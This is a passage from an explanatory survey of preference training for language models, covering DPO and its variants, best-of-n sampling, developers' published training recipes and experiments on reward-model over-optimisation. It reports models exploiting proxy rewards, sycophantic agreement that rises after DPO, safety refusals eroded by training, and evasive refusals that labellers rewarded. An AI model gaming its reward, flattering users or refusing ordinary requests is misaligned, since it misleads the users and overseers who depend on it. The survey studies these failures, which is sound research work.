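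A fall in a preferred answer's probability isn't always a mistake; it depends on whether the answers that gain probability are good. The formula for the best policy also lowers the probability of a mediocre answer, even one that wins some comparisons. In the earlier table of three answers, B beats A, but at β = 0.5 B's probability drops from 0.30 to 0.16 because C is better than both. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related rule for a single small step: an answer becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit rewards predict. An answer that wins 60% of the time when the policy implies 70% will become less likely.

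Razin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting, using DPO to train small models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a statement to agree or disagree with, and each answer was a single token. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

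Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state, a list of numbers, by a list stored for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the first word's list minus the second's. Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction can remove much of what makes "No" a negative answer, and the remaining direction may match the list for "Yes" better. For longer answers, they derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal states are across the chosen and rejected answers. The pairs with the highest similarity contributed most to displacement.

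The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to keep the chosen answers likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers also became much less likely on test pairs, so the drop in probability isn't confined to the training data.

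### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, up to a constant for each prompt, and if the comparisons are plentiful and cover all the answers. Neither condition is likely to hold for a chat model.

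Coverage is the first condition to fail. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference model produces answers 1 and 2 each half the time and never produces answer 3. The data consist of a single preference for answer 1 over answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

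The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever answer 2 has no probability and answer 1 has some, regardless of how much the third answer has. The RLHF solution is one of these minimisers, but there are infinitely many others. They arise in the last step of the derivation, which replaces the optimal policy with an arbitrary one. The optimal policy never gives an answer that the reference model never gives, but the DPO loss does not enforce this restriction.

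A real language model gives every answer some probability, and training starts from the reference model, so a real run need not end near the last row, but the loss does nothing to prevent it. RLHF has this difficulty too, because its reward model has to estimate scores for answers that nobody compared. However, it computes the KL penalty on answers the policy is currently producing, so a large shift towards unjudged answers at least increases the penalty.

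The second condition fails because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, $\theta$. The answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. At β = 1 it ends near $\theta = 1$, where the probability of the second answer, which is the best, has fallen from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with the true rewards would move $\theta$ to about −1 and give the best answer two thirds of the time.

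Every label in that example follows the Bradley–Terry model, and more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons in its dataset, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so the mix of pairs affects which answers the policy favors. In RLHF, a flexible enough reward model can fit all three comparisons at once, and their proportions then matter much less.

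According to some papers, DPO and RLHF also diverge where the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gave B 100 times as often as A, the best policy still gives B more often. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proves that the optimal DPO policy can favour the minority's answer in this way. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) concludes that the two methods then pursue different objectives, and proposes adding constraints that make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one.

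That conclusion looks too strong. The derivation of DPO holds whichever answer ends up more probable, and Yang and colleagues accept that the RLHF optimum also ranks B first in such cases. The limitation comes from the KL penalty, which both methods share. A falling DPO loss is therefore no evidence that the policy now gives the chosen answer more often than the rejected one.

### Four changes to the loss

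Identity preference optimization (IPO) deals with preferences that look certain, as they do when each pair has only one judgement. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, and so does a reward model's. But in practice a separate reward model tends not to fit the data so completely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that DPO loses this restraint and may produce a policy that always gives the same answer.

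Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore replaced the reward in the objective with the probability of beating an answer from some fixed policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the KL penalty. The resulting loss is a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

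With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. If labellers disagree about a pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first answer, the gap that minimises the loss is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$ for IPO and $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for DPO.

| Share favouring the first answer | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
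| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The same β means something different in the two losses. A gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 148. If the reference model made the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one, a policy can therefore have zero IPO loss and still rank the pair wrongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. IPO doesn't prevent displacement either, because its loss still depends only on the difference. Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they repeated their single-token tests with IPO.

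KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, removes the need for pairs. People who use a chat model may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they seldom compare two replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues drew on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For one answer with log-probability change $\Delta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta - z_0))\right] & \text{if the answer is good,} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \Delta))\right] & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

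The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it with little computation by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Suppose β is 0.1, $\lambda_D$ is 1 and a good answer's log-probability has risen by 5. If $z_0$ is 1, the loss is 0.40. If the policy achieved the rise by drifting so far that $z_0$ is also 5, the loss is 0.5, the same as if the policy had not changed.

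The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With ten bad examples for each good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good ones 10 to 15 times as heavily. They also found that KTO could match DPO even after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. KTO gives surprising labels less weight than DPO does. If a good answer's $\beta(\Delta - z_0)$ is −4, its gradient weight is about 7% of the maximum, whereas a DPO pair ranked wrongly by the same amount gets 98%. The lower weight helps when a label is wrong, but it may prevent KTO from learning hard examples that are labeled correctly.

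Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on chosen answers alone, the rejected answers became more likely as well, because both were the same sort of text. They added a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}.$$

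$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If it is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Hong and colleagues used a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT term dominates and directly counteracts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. ORPO saves memory because it needs no reference model, but its loss therefore doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

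SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also drops the reference model, but keeps the separate SFT stage. It was meant to fix a mismatch in DPO, whose loss depends on changes relative to the reference model, while at the time of use only the policy's own probabilities matter. DPO also adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so an answer's length affects the size of its implicit reward. SimPO uses the average per token and demands a margin, $\gamma$:

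$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \frac{s}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a scale factor, which papers usually write as β even though there is no KL penalty. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected answer is more probable as a whole, but the chosen one has the higher average per token, at −0.8 against −1.0. With $s = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the scaled difference is 0.4, which is less than the margin $\gamma$, so the loss is still 1.04 and training continues to widen the gap. As in DPO, the average log-probabilities of both answers can still fall together.

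### Sampling and selecting

A developer who already has a reward model can avoid both policy gradients and these losses by using best-of-$n$ sampling. The SFT model writes $n$ answers to the user's prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward, without changing any parameters. With $n = 16$, there is an 81% chance that the returned answer is in the top tenth of the SFT model's possible answers, as ranked by the reward model.

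Always taking the best of $n$ answers produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is 0.64 for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. Because it grows slowly, best-of-n is a fairly safe way to use an imperfect reward model, but moving far from the original model takes many answers per prompt. Reaching the divergence of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their sentiment task would take about 60,000.

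Rejection sampling avoids repeating that computation for every user. Developers generate the answers once, keep the best one for each prompt, and fine-tune the model to imitate the answers they kept. The first update is the same as a REINFORCE step in which the best answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even if they were nearly as good. It directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, and bad answers become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

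Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated. A person, a reward model or another language model picks the winner, the developer updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. This addresses the cause of the coverage problem. If probability shifts to the secular condolence, that reply appears in the new pairs, and a judge can mark it down or approve it. But people can't judge pairs fast enough, so the developer usually relies on a learned judge again.

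Fresh pairs also take a lot of computing to generate, and poor answers from the current policy can make training unstable, as Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Some methods filter the answers before using them. Others keep the old data but give less weight to answers that the current policy would be unlikely to write.

Human labels cost far more than generated answers. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore suggest generating a large pool of answers and labelling only the most informative pairs. They proved upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. The choice of pairs affects both bounds only through a matrix that describes how precisely the labels determine the policy's parameters. Labelling even a large number of pairs is therefore a poor use of the budget if the important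 parameters remain uncertain.

### Learning without a single score

All the methods described so far that fit a reward, explicit or implicit, score each answer separately. Nash learning from human feedback instead compares answers in pairs. Zeng and colleagues describe a preference model that takes two answers together and outputs the probability, $P(y \succ y')$, that the first wins. This model can represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of individual scores can represent.

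Without scores there may be no best answer to aim for, so training becomes a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each policy is rewarded for writing answers that beat the other's and penalized for straying from the reference model. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can do better by changing alone. The game is symmetric and has only one equilibrium, so the two policies are the same at that equilibrium, and no rival can beat that shared policy more than half the time once the penalties are counted.

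IPO's objective has the same form, except that the opponent is fixed. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that if the opponent is instead the current policy, minimising the IPO loss on fresh pairs amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. The IPO-MD variant draws its answers from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The optimisation is difficult because improving one side changes the problem the other side faces. Zeng and colleagues note that the updates must be conservative for the final policy, and not just an average over the run, to converge to the equilibrium.

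## What developers report about their training

In their papers, developers report which of these methods they used to train their chat models and who or what judged the answers. About 40 contractors made all the comparisons for InstructGPT, released in early 2022. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it needed very few human annotations for its latest model, because the model graded its own answers against written criteria.

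### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues built a separate dataset for each stage of training. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts, each with an answer from a labeller. Labellers also wrote almost nine-tenths of these prompts, because customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the older GPT-3 models. The reward model dataset had 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers, and the labellers' rankings gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs. The 31,000 unlabelled prompts for the PPO stage all came from customers.

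More than 96% of the text was in English, and nearly half the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement. If that share holds for the whole set, there were about 365 such prompts, which are few examples from which to learn what people think is right. Labellers' values could also have affected how they ranked replies to more ordinary requests, such as requests for advice.

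OpenAI recruited the labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the pass mark was about 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with a pass mark of about six. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

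This screening favoured people whose judgments were already close to the researchers', but it doesn't seem to have made the labellers agree with each other more. Those who passed agreed 73% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hadn't screened agreed 77% of the time. Only 19 labellers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

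OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It therefore tested the model by a somewhat different standard from the one it had used in training. In the evaluation guidelines, OpenAI reminded labellers that "the president" needn't mean the American one, and told them to decide close calls by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A labeller comparing replies to the grieving user would then rely on their own taste in condolences, which may not be the user's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and write that they aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

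The PPO stage used 256,000 answers and a β of 0.02. It made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI therefore mixed in further training on the original pretraining text, which reversed much of the decline.

### Fresh comparisons every week

InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared answers from the SFT model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic kept giving its workers newer models to talk to. A worker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Workers picked the better reply for the helpfulness data, but for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse reply. Picking the worse reply explored bad behaviour thoroughly but gave the model few examples of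 good behaviour under provocation, and the researchers advised others not to copy it.

The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons used replies from models without any RLHF. Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons used best-of-$n$ sampling, usually with 16 answers. For the last 22,000, all about helpfulness, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for five weeks and had workers talk to the new policy. This gave the reward model more training pairs in which both replies were good, where it had been less accurate. Workers clearly preferred the resulting models, but the pool of workers had also changed over the same period and had probably improved, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with datasets of equal size.

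At one stage, about 20 people in the United States had produced some 80% of Anthropic's human feedback data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

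*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons between model replies, in weekly batches. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model struggled with two aims that often conflict. During PPO, the reward was based on the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

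Meta trained five versions of Llama 2-Chat, using only rejection sampling for the first four and adding PPO for the fifth. For rejection sampling, it generated answers only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models to imitate the best ones. The third version was trained only on samples from the second, and it got worse at composing rhymes. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

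### Written principles and AI judges

Anthropic next tried replacing workers' judgements of harm with a language model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote two sets of 16 principles, one for each stage of training. In the supervised stage, they gave provocative prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, and it often complied. They had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

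In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model received them as a multiple-choice question, with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave to the two answers became the label, so the label could record a 60 to 40 preference, whereas a single human choice would have recorded only which answer was preferred. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up 43% of the total.

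One aim was transparency, because people can read a short list of principles but can't practically work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. The principles still left a lot to the judge's interpretation. Ideas of politeness differ between countries, for example, and the judge was a pretrained language model that had learned its standard of politeness from its training text. The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and recommended that a wider group redevelop them.

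Workers rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, but this wasn't a clean test of AI feedback against human feedback. When the human judgements were collected, workers tended to reward evasive refusals. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections, which put the model trained on the older judgements at a disadvantage.

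Adding more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score, and large models revised their answers about as well without writing a criticism first. Too much training produced a model that was harsh with users or comforted them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Developers now use AI judges to assess much more than harm. Song describes this shift and three known biases in the judges, which tend to favour longer answers, answers that come first, and answers from their own family of models. Developers can correct for length, swap the order, or use a judge from a different family. These remedies don't help if all the available judges share the same moral outlook.

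### DPO and automatic checks

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and kept rejection sampling. It trained the model in rounds, each with SFT on the selected answers followed by DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers kept a fine-tuning example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 itself gave it full marks. The two filters often gave different results, and keeping examples that passed either one captured the most good examples.

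In programming, developers can check a model's code by running it instead of asking a judge. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own solutions did not improve it and could even make it worse. Meta therefore tested each solution and gave the model the error messages so it could try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

Annotations by linguists and native speakers made up only 2.4% of Llama 3's fine-tuning data in languages other than English. Another 18.8% consisted of answers that the model generated to people's prompts and the reward model selected. The rest came from existing language-processing datasets (44.2%) and translated reasoning problems (34.6%). Meta otherwise avoided machine translation, partly so that the model wouldn't be trained only on tasks rooted in English-speaking culture.

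The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, added another stage for Tülu 3 in 2024. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of Tülu 3 and the later Olmo 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training shapes the model's answers in general, and the final stage uses automatic checks to improve skills such as mathematics.

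In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained without preference data by applying GRPO directly to a base model. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model because it found that the policy may learn to exploit one in large-scale training. It also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate one was correct.

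Preference training remains in use. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report gains from each of the three training stages for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers. They found that DPO improved the model beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they adjusted the preference pairs to encourage shorter replies.

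For most of those pairs, no person chose between the answers. In 125,000 of them, the chosen answer comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations. The first method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer. It suits DPO, whose loss depends on the contrast between two answers, but DPO will also learn any other consistent difference between the two Qwen models, including a difference in values.

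### Rubrics and models that grade themselves

Some developers now use rubrics for tasks that no automatic check can score, such as writing a condolence message. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model assesses the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one reward, whose quality is limited by the model's assessments.

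Under a rubric for the grieving user, a reply might earn points for acknowledging the loss, offering some next step and avoiding assuming a faith. The religious reply would lose points on the last criterion every time, before anyone had compared it with the others. A single line in a rubric can therefore decide a cultural question, but the line is explicit, so a critic who reads it can object.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the use of rubrics in training a large production model. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT followed by GRPO. Simple rules or test cases supply the reward where they can. For other tasks, the policy itself grades answers with the help of rubrics, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's grading as well as its answers.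 The company reports better results with only a minimal set of human annotations, and argues that the model's ability to reason makes its scores robust. But a model that grades its own answers is the extreme case of the family bias that Song describes.

DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

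where $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The final model writes an answer, and at each token DeepSeek moves its probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Unlike the RLHF objective, this loss contains no reward, so preferences affect the final model only through what the specialists have already learned.

| Model | Training after the base model | What judged the answers |
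|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, then PPO | About 40 contractors, through a reward model |
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, then rejection sampling in five versions, with PPO in the last | Human comparisons, through two reward models |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Rounds of SFT on selected answers and DPO | People, a reward model, Llama 3 itself and code tests |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | GRPO only | Automatic checks of accuracy and format |
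| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Model size or a GPT judge for most DPO pairs, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, then distillation into one model | Automatic checks, or the policy grading with rubrics |

### What the largest companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say much less about the models most people use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found that OpenAI gave no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work. Google's reports on the early Gemini models list SFT and RLHF as training stages but don't give the size of the preference data. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons from 2022, but none of the three companies has published the preference data or reward models used to train its current chat models.

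Developers publish some of their aims. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, a much longer successor to its 2022 principles. Both describe how the companies want their models to behave, so outsiders can compare a model's behavior with them. But the documents don't show how often the judges followed the text, how much weight it carried against other rewards, or who settled the cases it didn't cover.

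Olmo 3 suggests that open preference data can be more useful than Anthropic's researchers argued in 2022, when they said that publishing labels sheds little light on what a model has learned because there are too many for anyone to take in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used the preference pairs released by the Allen Institute to look for the source of sycophantic agreement, which means going along with a user's view to please them. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Outsiders couldn't run that comparison on a model whose preference data are secret.

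### Whether each part of a recipe was needed

A technical report is good evidence that a developer used a recipe and that the recipe can produce a capable model, but much weaker evidence that each part was needed. DeepSeek-V4 differs from its predecessor in architecture, pretraining data and several later training stages, so its higher scores don't show that self-grading works better than a reward model. The gains at each stage of Olmo 3's training are more informative, but they don't show that the same effort spent on a single stage would have achieved less.

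Copying one part of a successful training recipe may not bring the same benefit to another model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried delta learning on an Olmo 2 model with one billion parameters, using Qwen3-4B for the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. The new pairs underperformed, with gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. The cause could be the smaller model, the smaller gap between the two Qwen models or something else.

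A clear rise in test scores after reinforcement learning can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open experiments with verifiable rewards start from models whose pretraining data are secret. If those data included the test questions, a meaningless reward can raise the score as much as a correct one. They therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, with public data that they had filtered to remove overlaps with the tests.

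### How much still comes from people

In the published recipes, people now make only a small share of the judgements directly. They judged all 1.4 million of Meta's own comparisons for Llama 2 and 43% of those in *Constitutional AI*, but at most about 10,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's 260,000 pairs. DeepSeek-V4's developers describe their human annotations as minimal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well pay for far more human judgement, but they have not published figures that would show whether they do.

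People still have a great deal of indirect influence. They write many of the prompts, principles, rubrics and automatic tests, and they choose which model acts as judge. That model was itself trained on human text and often on earlier human preferences. But this influence is now concentrated among fewer people. An average InstructGPT labeller ranked answers to about 800 of the 33,000 prompts, so one person with unusual views on grief could have only a limited effect. Someone who writes a rubric, by contrast, affects every answer that a model grades with it.

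## Experiments on reward models

The formula for the best policy shows that a small error in the reward can dominate a model's answers, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency with human judges would take a huge number of new labels, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a large reward model that could score any answer on demand.

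### How the true score rises and falls

They called this large model the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. As they optimised a policy against each proxy, they recorded the policy's gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

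They fitted one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning (RL). If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ is the gain in gold score, then

$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ means faster improvement at first, and a larger $b$ means over-optimisation sets in sooner. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. The RL curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, best-of-$n$ would peak at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At a divergence of 16, its answers would be no better than the starting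 policy's.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that RL moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. An answer with a very high proxy score is usually good, but noise has usually raised its score too. If the noise is independent of true quality and has a quarter of its variance, 80% of any gain in proxy score is real. Such noise shrinks the gains but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the proxy may reward length itself, and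 the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping.

In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### More data, larger models and fresh labels

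Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores and a slower decline afterward. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because with fewer the proxies did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

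Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They reason that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ answers lies on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ above the mean, and no policy can do better than choose that one. A KL divergence of $K$ separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Moving the policy much further than $K = \log M$ therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. In practice the useful distance is even smaller, because only some of the comparisons are relevant to any one prompt.

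They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the rule explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% for a rule in which the gain grows in proportion to $M$. The rule implies slow growth, since the square root of $\log M$ is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. However, they only selected or reweighted answers from the original model and did not train a policy.

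DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted the results well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can appear before training has gone through the data once.

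With these direct methods, policy size does seem to matter. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. This needn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because in DPO the policy also serves as the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

Collecting fresh labels is another defence against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the final score rises by $b\,d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Later experiments reported in the same survey agree at least in direction, since retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but each further round helped less.

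These experiments measure how far a proxy reward model departs from the gold model's labels. They can't detect cases where those labels are wrong, as with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Length and other shallow cues

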